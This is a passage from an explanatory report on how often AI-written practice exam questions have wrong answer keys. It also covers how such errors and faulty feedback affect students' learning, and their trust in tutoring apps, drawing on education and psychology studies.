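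Students' complaints are another source of evidence. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors wrote practice questions live for students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school admission exam. Students could press a button to disagree with an answer. They objected most often to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on about 11% of the quantitative questions they answered.

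Student objections are an imperfect measure of errors, because students may object to a correct answer key after making a mistake themselves, or accept a wrong one because they trust the tutor. Objections do seem somewhat informative, since tutors whose practice questions experts preferred also tended to receive fewer objections (a rank correlation of 0.71).

The error rate can also differ between the parts of a question. *Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, a paper at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, compares human-written and model-written questions using RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China. The models' keys contained fewer hallucinations than the human-written keys, but their distractors contained more. The distractor result is harder to interpret because distractors are supposed to be wrong.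 An invented detail in one doesn't make the marking unfair, though it may make the option easy to rule out.

Results also differ by subject, even within one field. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, medical faculty reviewed 260 AI-written questions, discarded 25.4%, edited 33.1% and kept 41.5% unchanged. They kept 60% of the molecular pathology questions unchanged but discarded 41.7% of those on clinical microbiology. Faculty may discard a question because it is dull or too easy, so these figures measure editing work more than errors.

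| Source | Model and subject | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchesne and colleagues | Unnamed model, AP subjects, after a filter that rejects about 36% | Eight AP teachers | 2.2% incorrect, or 5.8% including those with several valid answers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, Grade 12 mathematics | Mathematics educators who saw the key | 4.5% and 6.4% incorrect |
| Lipow and Rowe | Four models under 8 GB, introductory AI | The researchers | 8% of multiple-choice and 24% of true/false questions unusable |
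| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | Gemini and GPT models, SAT-style questions | Model judges | 1% to 2% with serious problems |
| Northcutt and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, GRE quantitative questions | Students | About 11% disputed |

The Campus AI figure is the most useful for exam practice because it comes from experienced AP teachers and from exercises that had passed the product's filter. That filter rejects over a third of candidates, so the rate for unfiltered questions is probably higher.

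### A field test in 91 college classes

Students' answers provide another way to check questions. In the spring of 2025, Isley and colleagues ran one of the largest field studies of this kind. They began with 182 American college classes and obtained exam data from 121. After excluding 30 classes that had taken hand-assembled pilot exams, they had 91 classes and 1,686 students.

In 71 of these classes, 1,208 students took a ten-question exam that OpenAI's o3-mini had written from the course's own materials. The model wrote questions one at a time, and a second copy of it accepted or rejected each one until 20 had been accepted. After a final round of judging, which included the check on the answer keys, the ten hardest questions became the exam. In the other 20 classes, all in statistics, 478 students took ten questions that o3-mini had selected from the 2012 AP Statistics practice exam to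 fit each course. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from.

Every student had also taken the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of term. Those results let the researchers put all the students on one scale of ability. They used a standard two-parameter model, in which the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The *difficulty* β is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of getting the question right. The *discrimination* α is how steeply that chance rises with ability, and so how well the question separates stronger from weaker students.

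| | o3-mini questions | AP Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Peak reliability of a ten-question exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With these averages, the formula gives a student of average ability a 64% chance of answering a typical o3-mini question correctly and a 40% chance for a typical AP question. For a student one standard deviation above average, the chances are 87% and 69%. The o3-mini questions were clearly easier, but the two sets separated students about equally well, since the difference in discrimination was small (0.09, interval −0.09 to 0.25). The o3-mini exams were slightly more reliable, meaning that a slightly larger share of the variation in estimated ability reflected real differences between students.

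The comparison is limited because Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and the AP questions went only to statistics classes, while the o3-mini exams covered computer science, chemistry and other subjects. The model also has to treat each student's ability as constant over the term. An exam that a statistics instructor wrote for the course might have done better than a selection from a general practice exam.

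The main difficulty in estimating the error rate is that good average statistics do not prove that every answer key was right. A wrong key should make a question discriminate badly between stronger and weaker learners. With a key like the 561 metres in the physics problem, stronger learners are less likely to give the "correct" answer, so the discrimination parameter α is negative.

Examiners find bad questions by looking for ones on which stronger students do worse than weaker students. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, researchers dropped one of 15 expert-written questions because its discrimination index was −0.22. This index is normally the share of top-scoring students who get a question right minus the share of bottom-scoring students who do, so a negative value means the stronger students did worse. The researchers noted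 unclear wording in the key.

The model that Isley and colleagues fitted estimates the logarithm of α, so α is always positive. A question with a wrong key would therefore get a low positive value instead of a negative one. None of the o3-mini questions fell into the study's "low" band, compared with 8.3% of the AP questions (two of 24). This is mildly reassuring about the o3-mini keys.

This is weak evidence, though. When few students answer a question, this kind of model pulls its estimate towards the average for all questions, and only about 17 students per class took the o3-mini exams, so a few wrong answer keys could go unnoticed. A question with a wrong key can also look like an ordinary hard question if hardly anyone picks the keyed option, because strong and weak students then get it wrong at similar rates. No human expert confirmed the keys, so the study supports the claim that o3-mini's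 questions measured students about as well as AP questions, but it does not give an error rate.

### What still goes wrong in late 2026

Older rates are mainly of historical interest. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models released by 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, as college algebra tutors. Evaluators played the student on 30 problems with each model. The models reached the right final answer in 88.6% of the conversations, but the two reviewers judged an average of 56.6% to be correct throughout. For the best model, GPT-4o, one reviewer judged 70% correct throughout and the other 80%.

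The strongest models of late 2026 prove new theorems in research mathematics and are unlikely to make algebra mistakes at anything like that rate. The gap between final answers and steps is still instructive, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps, just as a student's chance of seeing a faulty question grows with the number of questions. If each of ten statements in a conversation has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of such conversations will contain an error. A long explanation has many places to go wrong, so a team should have its experts check the explanations as well as the answer keys.

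Cheap models remain a problem because many products use them. In the GRE study by Northcutt and colleagues, a tutoring session cost an average of about 7 cents to run with Google's Gemma 4 31B and $21.24 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. An error rate measured on a leading model is a poor guide to the error rate of an app that runs on a small one, and a company that switches models needs to measure its error rate again.

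Questions with figures are another weak point. In *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT 4.1 mini on the free-response questions from ten years of AP Physics 1 and 2 exams. They used the free or standard versions available to students in late 2025. Three physics teachers marked the answers with the official scoring guidelines, and average scores ranged from 82% to 92%.

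The models did best on algebra and lost marks where they had to read a diagram or think in three dimensions. One question showed two blocks sliding down frictionless ramps of equal height but different shapes. In several answers, the blocks reached the floor at the same time, because the models did not account for a block on a steeper ramp picking up speed sooner. All four models misread pressure and volume values from a graph and so predicted the wrong direction of heat flow later in the same question. They also often mixed up series and parallel circuits and misapplied the right-hand rule for magnetic forces.

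These scores measure how well models solve questions, which is a different task from writing them. They still matter here because a model that misreads a circuit diagram is poor at checking an answer key that depends on one. Newer models probably read figures better, but a team that publishes questions with diagrams should measure the error rate for those questions separately. If 5% of the questions in a bank have figures, a 20% error rate among them adds only one percentage point to the overall rate, so the problem would be easy to miss.

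Questions that break course conventions are harder to fix with a better model, because the right answer depends on what a particular class has learned. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), a teacher generated a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal in the same study restricted teachers' use of ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook.

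A student can lose a mark this way on one of the zyBooks questions, which asks which keyword introduces an additional branch between "if" and "else". The key is "elif", which is right in Python, but the question names no language, and the options include "else if", the Java form. Students in a Python course would have no trouble with it, but in a general computing quiz, Java students who chose "else if" would be marked wrong. A programming expert who answered without seeing the key might choose either, so the sample needs at least one reviewer who teaches the course.

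## What a wrong question does to learning

Even when a question bank has a low error rate, most students who practise regularly will meet a faulty question. How much this harms them depends on what they remember afterwards. Long before language models wrote multiple-choice tests, psychologists found that students can pick up false answers from such tests even when nothing is wrong with the questions.

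### False answers from sound questions

Answering a question about a fact makes the fact easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general-knowledge test on which they had to supply the answers themselves. Taking the first test raised scores on the second considerably, but people also gave some of the wrong options from the first test as answers on the second. They did this more often when the first test had listed more wrong options. Roediger and Marsh had warned people not to guess, so the people who gave these wrong answers probably believed many of them.

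Suppose a quiz asks who wrote *Federalist* No. 10, one of the essays that argued for the US Constitution. The answer is James Madison, but a student who knows that Alexander Hamilton wrote most of the essays may reason that it was probably Hamilton. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) attribute lasting false answers to this kind of faulty reasoning rather than to familiarity with the wrong option. If familiarity were the cause, reading Hamilton's name could mislead even a student who chose Madison. *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions* (Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger), which used retired questions from a set of US subject exams, gives a similar account of earlier findings, in which students choose a wrong option and then believe it was right.

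In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, the benefit of testing and the number of false answers both fell over a week, but neither disappeared. A false answer learned the night before an exam is therefore probably more harmful than one learned a month earlier. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues still conclude that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm.

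Telling students the right answer reduces the harm further. As the title of Butler and Roediger's *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008) indicates, feedback helps students remember more correct answers and give fewer false ones. For example, the student who chose Hamilton learns that the correct answer was Madison.

When the answer key is wrong, feedback reinforces errors instead of correcting them. If the key is Hamilton, the app marks the student who guessed Hamilton as right and the one who knew it was Madison as wrong. The explanation may add that Hamilton wrote 51 of the 85 Federalist essays, which is true and makes the false answer more convincing. If faulty reasoning is what makes students retain a wrong option, an explanation that supplies the reasoning should make them more likely to retain it. This is an inference, because the memory experiments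 used ordinary tests and accurate feedback.

### Wrong marks in a programming course

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of wrong marks on students in an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois. The students wrote short English descriptions of what a piece of code does. A simple statistical program, not a language model, marked the descriptions and was right about 87% of the time.

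In the study, 65 students each answered six or eight practice questions. To produce more wrong marks, the researchers made the program always accept answers to two of the questions and always reject answers to two others. After each mark, students saw correct model answers. They then answered a slightly altered version of each question, for instance with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than".

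Some students did all this alone in an online survey, while others explained their thinking to an interviewer as they went. The researchers estimated the chance that a student would get the altered question right:

| Practice answer | Mark | Later success, survey | Later success, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 16% | 29% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
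| Right | Wrong | 36% | 62% |

Students whose wrong answers the program accepted did worst in both settings. In the survey, an estimated 20% of them realised they had made a mistake, compared with 75% of those whose wrong answers the program rejected. Many skipped the model answers once they saw that they had passed, while others read them and decided their own answer was similar enough. In 91 cases, students got the altered question wrong after the program accepted a wrong answer, and in 55 of those they repeated the mistake or added new ones.

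Rejecting a correct answer did less consistent harm. Survey students did much worse afterwards, but interviewed students did about as well as those whose correct answers the program had accepted. Li and colleagues suspect that explaining their thinking protected the interviewed students. Most of the harm was to how students worded their answers. In 22 of the 23 cases where the later answer was wrong, the student still understood the code. After the program rejected a correct answer, one student decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, left out the same kind of detail later and lost the mark.

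A student who calculates 379.5 metres when the app accepts only 561 cannot put the difference down to wording, because either the formula or the app is wrong. The programming study is therefore less relevant to this student than to the one who forgot the ½ and got full marks.

The estimates are also rough. The researchers could not randomly assign who would write a wrong answer, so they had to adjust statistically for differences between students and questions. The survey's figure for correct answers marked wrong is based on only 19 cases.

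### Feedback that is always wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. The study was registered in advance, which makes it harder to choose the analysis to suit the results. All the learners worked through twelve mathematics problems, covering three learning objectives, on an open-source tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback with errors in half of the pieces, one received feedback with errors in every piece, and one received no feedback.

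In each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after practice, and their learning gain was the difference between the two scores. Repeating the questions may have raised the second score by itself, but all four groups repeated them.

Steinbach and colleagues report that the group whose feedback always contained errors learned more than the group with no feedback, as did the group with accurate feedback. They found no such advantage for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. The group whose feedback always contained errors was also more confused and spent longer on the problems than the group with no feedback.

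Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. Two findings support this. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong. They also report no similar increase in time for the group with accurate feedback, so the extra time doesn't seem to come just from having feedback to read.

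There is also independent evidence that students can learn from mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research on erroneous worked examples, in which students who study and correct faulty solutions can understand the material better than students who see only correct ones. Finding the mistake is the task in those exercises, though, whereas a student reading an answer key expects it to be right. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, acknowledges that a student might learn to think critically by catching a tutor's error, but the assistant's developers still aim to minimise false feedback.

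Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the feedback affected learning. This finding fits less well with the explanation that noticing errors produced the learning, because learners who noticed more errors should then have gained more. The more knowledgeable learners may have had less left to learn, or the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

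Another possibility is that the faulty feedback was still useful. Feedback that contains an error can have four correct steps and one wrong one, and a learner may get more from the four correct steps than from no feedback. The trial did not distinguish between types of error, such as a slip in the last line and a false method.

The half-wrong group's gain was not significantly above that of learners without feedback, but this does not show that this group learned less than the group with only faulty feedback. With about 63 learners in each group, a modest real difference could easily turn out to be either significant or not.

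### Why occasional errors are harder to notice

If it matters whether learners notice errors, a tutor that is always wrong may be safer than one that is usually right, because a learner who finds the first three explanations odd will start to check the rest. A learner who has read ten good explanations has little reason to question the eleventh.

If a learner has a 15% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 15% after one error, 62% after six and 86% after twelve (1 − 0.85¹²). The real gap between learners who meet few errors and those who meet many is probably wider, because noticing one error makes a learner more alert to the next.

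Students who use a practice app are mostly in the last position, because at a low error rate each sees only one or two faulty questions. Each student also saw few errors in GPT-4's feedback on the Munich statistics exam. Herklotz and colleagues found more than 30 faulty pieces of feedback on each of two tasks, but between one and five on each of 19 others, across all the students.

Steinbach and colleagues measured each learner's average gain, which could stay high even if a single wrong explanation had taught the learner a false rule. Their trial should therefore not reassure anyone about an app with a low error rate, although a low rate is still far better than a high one.

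Their trial also leaves open whether learners found faulty feedback useful, because its published summary contradicts itself. The summary first ranks the group with only faulty feedback above the other two feedback groups on perceived usefulness, then reports that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The second statement fits better with the learners' lower ratings for accuracy, but that doesn't settle which is correct.

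### Errors in a statistics chatbot

The 15% in the calculation above comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025). Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. Tiffany Li, who also co-led the programming study, describes the details in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) in Stevens News, which Li's university publishes.

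The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook, a search engine, and a button under every reply for reporting problems, with a small payment as an incentive to use it. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The problems were part of the same session, so the gap partly reflects people following bad advice that was still on the screen. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered self-efficacy, which is learners' belief in their ability to succeed.

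Some participants probably noticed errors without reporting them. In the programming study's survey, 17 of 36 students said they had not reported every marking mistake they saw. A 15% reporting rate may therefore understate how many errors people notice, but most errors could be harmless only if people noticed far more than 15% of them.

The interviews explain why textbooks and search engines helped so little. Participants often checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners may know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also cites two reasons from earlier work, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. For example, a student with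 a worksheet due tomorrow may skip checking an answer to save time.

The chatbot study's results look very different from those of Steinbach and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. The chatbot study compared faulty help with accurate help, while the surprising result in the mathematics trial came from comparing faulty feedback with none. The errors planted in the chatbot study also concerned the very topic the learner was practising. Together, the studies suggest that poor help can sometimes be better than no help and still be much worse than good help.

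### Stronger and weaker students

Prior knowledge seems to protect students from false explanations. In the chatbot study, learners who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when they met errors. So did women, for reasons the study's summary does not establish. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. In the mathematics trial, learners who knew more rated faulty feedback as less accurate, though this did not change how much they learned.

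The programming study found a different pattern for wrong answers that the program accepted. In the survey, students who expected an A recognised the program's mistake 18% of the time, compared with 28% for students who expected a lower grade. The stronger students' chance of getting the altered question right fell from 45% to 19%, and the weaker students' from 24% to 11%. Both fell by more than half, but the stronger students' chance fell by more percentage points because they had been more likely to learn from an accurate mark.

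Confidence may explain the difference. A good student who makes a mistake is often sure of the answer, and a tick reinforces that belief. A weaker student may be less certain and read the model answer anyway. But one interviewed student, who wrote only wrong answers, accepted whatever mark appeared because they had no way to judge it. About two-thirds of the participants expected an A, so the figures for weaker students come from around 20 people.

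Li suggests keeping chatbots from students until they know the basics, perhaps until they are preparing for a test, which would make exam practice one of the safer uses of generated material. But students who revise sensibly spend most of their time on the topics they know least, where they are also least able to recognise a wrong answer key.

### From wrong feedback to wrong keys

A wrong key in a practice question could do more harm than the errors in these studies. Students in the programming course saw correct model answers beside each false mark, so careful readers could find the mistake, but an app with a wrong key usually gives an explanation that supports it. The students also distrusted the program, and estimated that it rejected about 30% to 37% of correct answers. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that students considered this kind of automatic marking less reliable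 than multiple-choice marking, so they may be less inclined to question a multiple-choice key.

Other differences point towards less harm. A student revising for AP Physics has seen the formula in class and can look it up, whereas the chatbot's users were learning the topic as they went. If one question in a set of 50 has a wrong key, the other 49 are still useful practice. The student probably learns more from the whole set than from doing nothing, and the damage is limited to one fact or method, though it is greater if the exam tests that method in several questions.

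The closest evidence on wrong answer keys comes from much simpler tasks. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Brand and colleagues in which people had to choose the item that matched a sample. Those who received inaccurate feedback were less likely to learn the task. In another experiment, people learned nothing while the feedback was inaccurate and did not start learning immediately when it became accurate. But feedback is often the only guide in tasks like these, while a physics student can check one bad question against a textbook, a teacher and the rest of the course.

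None of these studies gave students realistic exam questions with an occasional wrong answer key and tested them days later. A trial could do this by giving every student the same 50 questions and randomly varying which two had a wrong key. A week later, researchers could test the students on a new version of each question and compare those who had seen the right key with those who had seen the wrong one. They could also record who had noticed the error. Researchers would have to correct the wrong keys after this test but before students sat the real exam.

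## What a wrong question does to trust

A student who notices a wrong key may avoid learning the false answer, but now has a reason to doubt the other keys in the app. Wang and Katsaggelos write that "silly mistakes" in generated questions make students spend extra time verifying answers, which lowers their trust and makes their learning less efficient. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), which describes a system that gives hints on factual questions, states that mistakes in marking learners' answers can affect their trust. Raj, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Caution*, call hallucination a major problem that erodes confidence in language models.

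None of these papers measured students' trust. Wang and Katsaggelos tested their question generator without any learners. Raj and colleagues gave four small open models passages with questions attached, and on average the models recognised only about half of the questions that could not be answered from the passage. That is a good reason to trust such models less, but no students took part. The mathematics trial by Steinbach and colleagues came closer to measuring trust, because learners rated feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, but a low rating doesn't show that a learner would stop using the feedback.

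### When a student disagrees with the key

A simple calculation shows how much a student should doubt an answer key when they disagree with it. Suppose 2% of the keys in a bank of four-option questions are wrong, and a student who usually gets 80% of questions right answers 1,000 of them. On the 980 questions with a correct key, the student disagrees with the key only by making a mistake, which happens 196 times. On the 20 with a wrong key, the student disagrees on the 16 they get right, and on two or three of the other four, where they pick a different wrong option. The key is therefore wrong in about 19 of the 215 disagreements, or 9%.

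In general, if e is the share of keys that are wrong and s is the student's usual share of right answers:

P(key wrong, given a disagreement) = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)(1 − s)), where d = 1 − (1 − s)/3

Here d is the chance that the student disagrees with a wrong key. The results depend heavily on how good the student is:

| Student's usual accuracy | 0.5% of keys wrong | 2% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong |
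|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 95% | 9% | 29% | 51% |
| 99% | 33% | 67% | 84% |

In a bank with 2% wrong keys, when a student who answers 95% of questions correctly disagrees with a key, the key is right only 71% of the time. Students learn most from a key when they disagree with it, because agreement only confirms their answer. Wrong keys therefore reduce the value of feedback most where students need it, and strong students lose that value first.

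The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that the student's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the keys and that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. A student who forgets the ½ in the physics problem will pick 561 metres and agree with the wrong key. If every mistake the student made matched the wrong key, the 9% would fall to 7.5%, so the first assumption matters little. The student's accuracy on the particular question matters more. A student who is right 80% of the time may be almost certain of a one-line calculation, and then the bottom row of the table is the better guide.

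Finding a wrong key should also raise a student's estimate of how many others are wrong. Suppose a student expects 1% of keys to be wrong, about as firmly as if they had already checked 100 questions and found one error. If they then find one wrong key in their first ten questions, their estimate should rise to 2 in 110, or 1.8%. For a student who answers 95% of questions correctly, this raises the chance that the key is wrong the next time their answer differs from it from 17% to 27%.

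### The time that checking takes

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. With 2% of keys wrong, the student who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the key about 21 times in 100 questions. At three minutes per check, the student spends just over an hour and finds fewer than two wrong keys. The student who is right 95% of the time makes about seven checks, which take about 20 minutes, and finds about two.

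Most of that hour is useful, because reworking a question is a good way to learn from a real mistake. The student loses time on the two questions with wrong keys, searching for an error in correct working. That search can take much longer than three minutes, because a student who finds no error may assume they have missed one.

*Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) describes a pilot in a database course, where Riazi and Rooshenas built a system in which a language model commented on students' database designs. Most students rated the comments favourably, but about a third of the comments led to a follow-up discussion because they were unclear or inaccurate, or because they left the student with further questions. That figure covers more than errors, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra work wrong answer keys alone create.

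### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

Students may react to an error more strongly than the error rate justifies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in a statistical formula faster than in a person when they see both make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and used information such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real past students had done there. A formula based on the same kind of data also made forecasts. Some participants first watched the formula make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. Some made 15 forecasts of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the formula's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

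The formula did better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the formula's in the business-school task, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the formula work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even for those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, though in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

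Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the formula at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had watched it forecast rated theirs at 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so the researchers ran the largest study, with 1,036 people, and found the effect again.

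Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the formula to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Students probably expect even more of an answer key, since a key is supposed to be right every time, so one wrong key could disappoint them more than a poor forecast would.

However, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true result after every forecast, so participants could see every error. A student given a wrong answer key sees only that it disagrees with their own answer. If they assume the mistake is theirs, their trust in the app doesn't fall.

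In six later experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them after a visible error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises the literature in a similar way. It cites research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after an error, regardless of how serious the error was, and other research in which they excused the same mistake more readily in a person. It also notes that experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are, which may be partly reasonable, since an expert who disagrees with an algorithm is more likely to be right than a non-expert who does.

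In some experiments, people show no aversion to algorithmic advice. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), 56% of participants initially followed a human financial adviser's advice and 57.7% followed an algorithm's. Use of both later dropped, then recovered by the tenth day to 65% for the algorithm and 58% for the human, a difference too small to be reliable. The participants came from an online work platform, whose users may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

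*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a possible explanation for the conflicting results: some studies describe the human as an expert and others do not. A student who compares the app with a respected physics teacher may therefore lose trust in it faster than one whose only alternative is a classmate. The paper also cites evidence that people keep using an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its advice, but most practice apps give students no such control over the answer key.

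Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another cause in seven preregistered studies. People often avoided algorithmic advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. The assumption is right for a wrong answer key, which stays wrong for every student who gets it unless someone corrects the question. None of these experiments involved exam practice, so they only suggest how students might react to a wrong key.

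### How students judge wrong solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. Students said whether each answer was correct and how confident they were, and were told not to use AI.

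The students accepted 6 of 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of 76 correct ones (21.1%), so they were more likely to be too suspicious than too trusting. However, 12 of the 16 wrongly rejected solutions came from a single question on electricity and magnetism. One sentence in the paper's results section reverses this comparison, but the counts for each question and the paper's discussion both support the figures given here.

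These students knew they were judging solutions, and half of the solutions were wrong. If they judged a 1,000-question practice bank with 2% wrong keys in the same way, they would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong keys and about 206 of the 980 right ones, or about 11 right keys for every wrong one. Students would probably become less suspicious after a long run of good questions, so they would reject fewer right keys but also catch fewer wrong ones. The learners in Li and colleagues' chatbot study, who also had statistics to practise, reported only about 15% of errors.

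The Duke students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse at judging the solutions (a rank correlation of −0.36). Those who were more confident that they could spot hallucinations also tended to do worse, but that result was not statistically significant. Both results are tentative because each student judged only four solutions and the study covered only one university. The first result could mean that regular use makes students less careful, or that students who find physics hard use AI more.

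Before the survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 physics questions, 100 times each, and let it answer only with a letter. It was right 76% of the time on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. A student who doubts an answer and asks the model again may therefore get the same wrong answer, and could easily take the repetition as confirmation.

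Visible slips can also reduce trust more than their importance warrants. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 14 students used ChatGPT while working with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Seven trusted ChatGPT and seven did not. Four of the seven who distrusted it mentioned syntax errors, which one student said were sometimes easy to find. One participant still distrusted the model even after doing better with its help. Two of the students who trusted it said they could because Dafny checked its suggestions. Being able to check answers may also help students trust exam-practice questions, but a student can test a physics answer with a formula sheet and a calculator and has no equally quick test for a question about the causes of the First World War.

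### What surveys of students show

Surveys mostly find that students are willing to use AI but worry about its accuracy, as the College Board found among American high-school students. Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, cite a survey of 399 university students in Hong Kong who were generally positive about generative AI but had reservations about its accuracy.

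Dang and Nguyen also ran their own experiment with econometrics students at King's College London. They told a random half of survey respondents how few of their classmates had spotted the hallucinations in a ChatGPT answer, then asked everyone about their worries and their confidence. According to the text, the informed students were more worried and less confident. The table shows the reverse, with average worry at 2.25 out of 4 among the informed students and 3.69 among the others. Only 43 students replied, and the group sizes also differ between the text and the table. The experiment therefore can't settle whether warnings about hallucinations make students more careful.

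A survey question about trust in AI also covers uses as different as essay help and translation. None of these surveys asked about answer keys, and students who distrust a chatbot's account of a historical event might still accept whatever a quiz marks as correct.

### Errors that students never notice

A wrong question causes distrust only if the student notices that something is wrong, and weaker students are less likely to notice a wrong answer key. If a student's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a student who is usually right 60% of the time will agree with a wrong key 13% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a student who is usually right 95% of the time. If the wrong key reflects a common misconception, the weaker student could agree with it up to 40% of the time. Students who agree with a wrong key are marked correct and may come to trust the app more.

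The habits of people who learn with chatbots make this worse. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a large study of everyday learning with language models, discusses how learners put convenience ahead of accuracy. It also cites research in which people trusted AI more when its output matched what they already believed. Good writing can also hide mistakes. Deutsch and Oca describe a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases and often preferred the model's answers for their clarity and professional tone.

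Trust can also grow as a system improves. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites research showing that people miss more of an automated aid's errors as the aid comes to seem more reliable. Lowering the error rate is still worthwhile. If a company cuts its share of questions with wrong answer keys from 4% to 1%, and its students become half as likely to notice each one (15% instead of 30%), the number of unnoticed wrong keys per 100 questions falls from 2.8 to 0.85. But the company is less likely to learn of each remaining error from students' complaints.

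Dang and Nguyen use the term *judgement burden* for the knowledge and effort that a learner needs to separate good AI output from bad before learning from it. They argue that this burden falls hardest on weaker students, who know less about the subject and often have less time and confidence. Their main example, from outside education, is a study that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. The stronger businesses did better and the weaker ones did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

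Students using a faulty question bank are in a similar position to entrepreneurs receiving business advice, since two students can see the same wrong answer key and only one may know enough to reject it. The comparison is limited because business advice rarely has one correct answer that an entrepreneur could look up afterwards.

### The comparison with textbooks

Students' expectations of an app depend partly on what they used before. In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, Daisy Christodoulou, a British writer on education and assessment, compares language-model tutors with textbooks and intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of teaching software that uses prepared material. Christodoulou puts the error rates of both older tools at or close to zero, especially from the second edition or version onwards.

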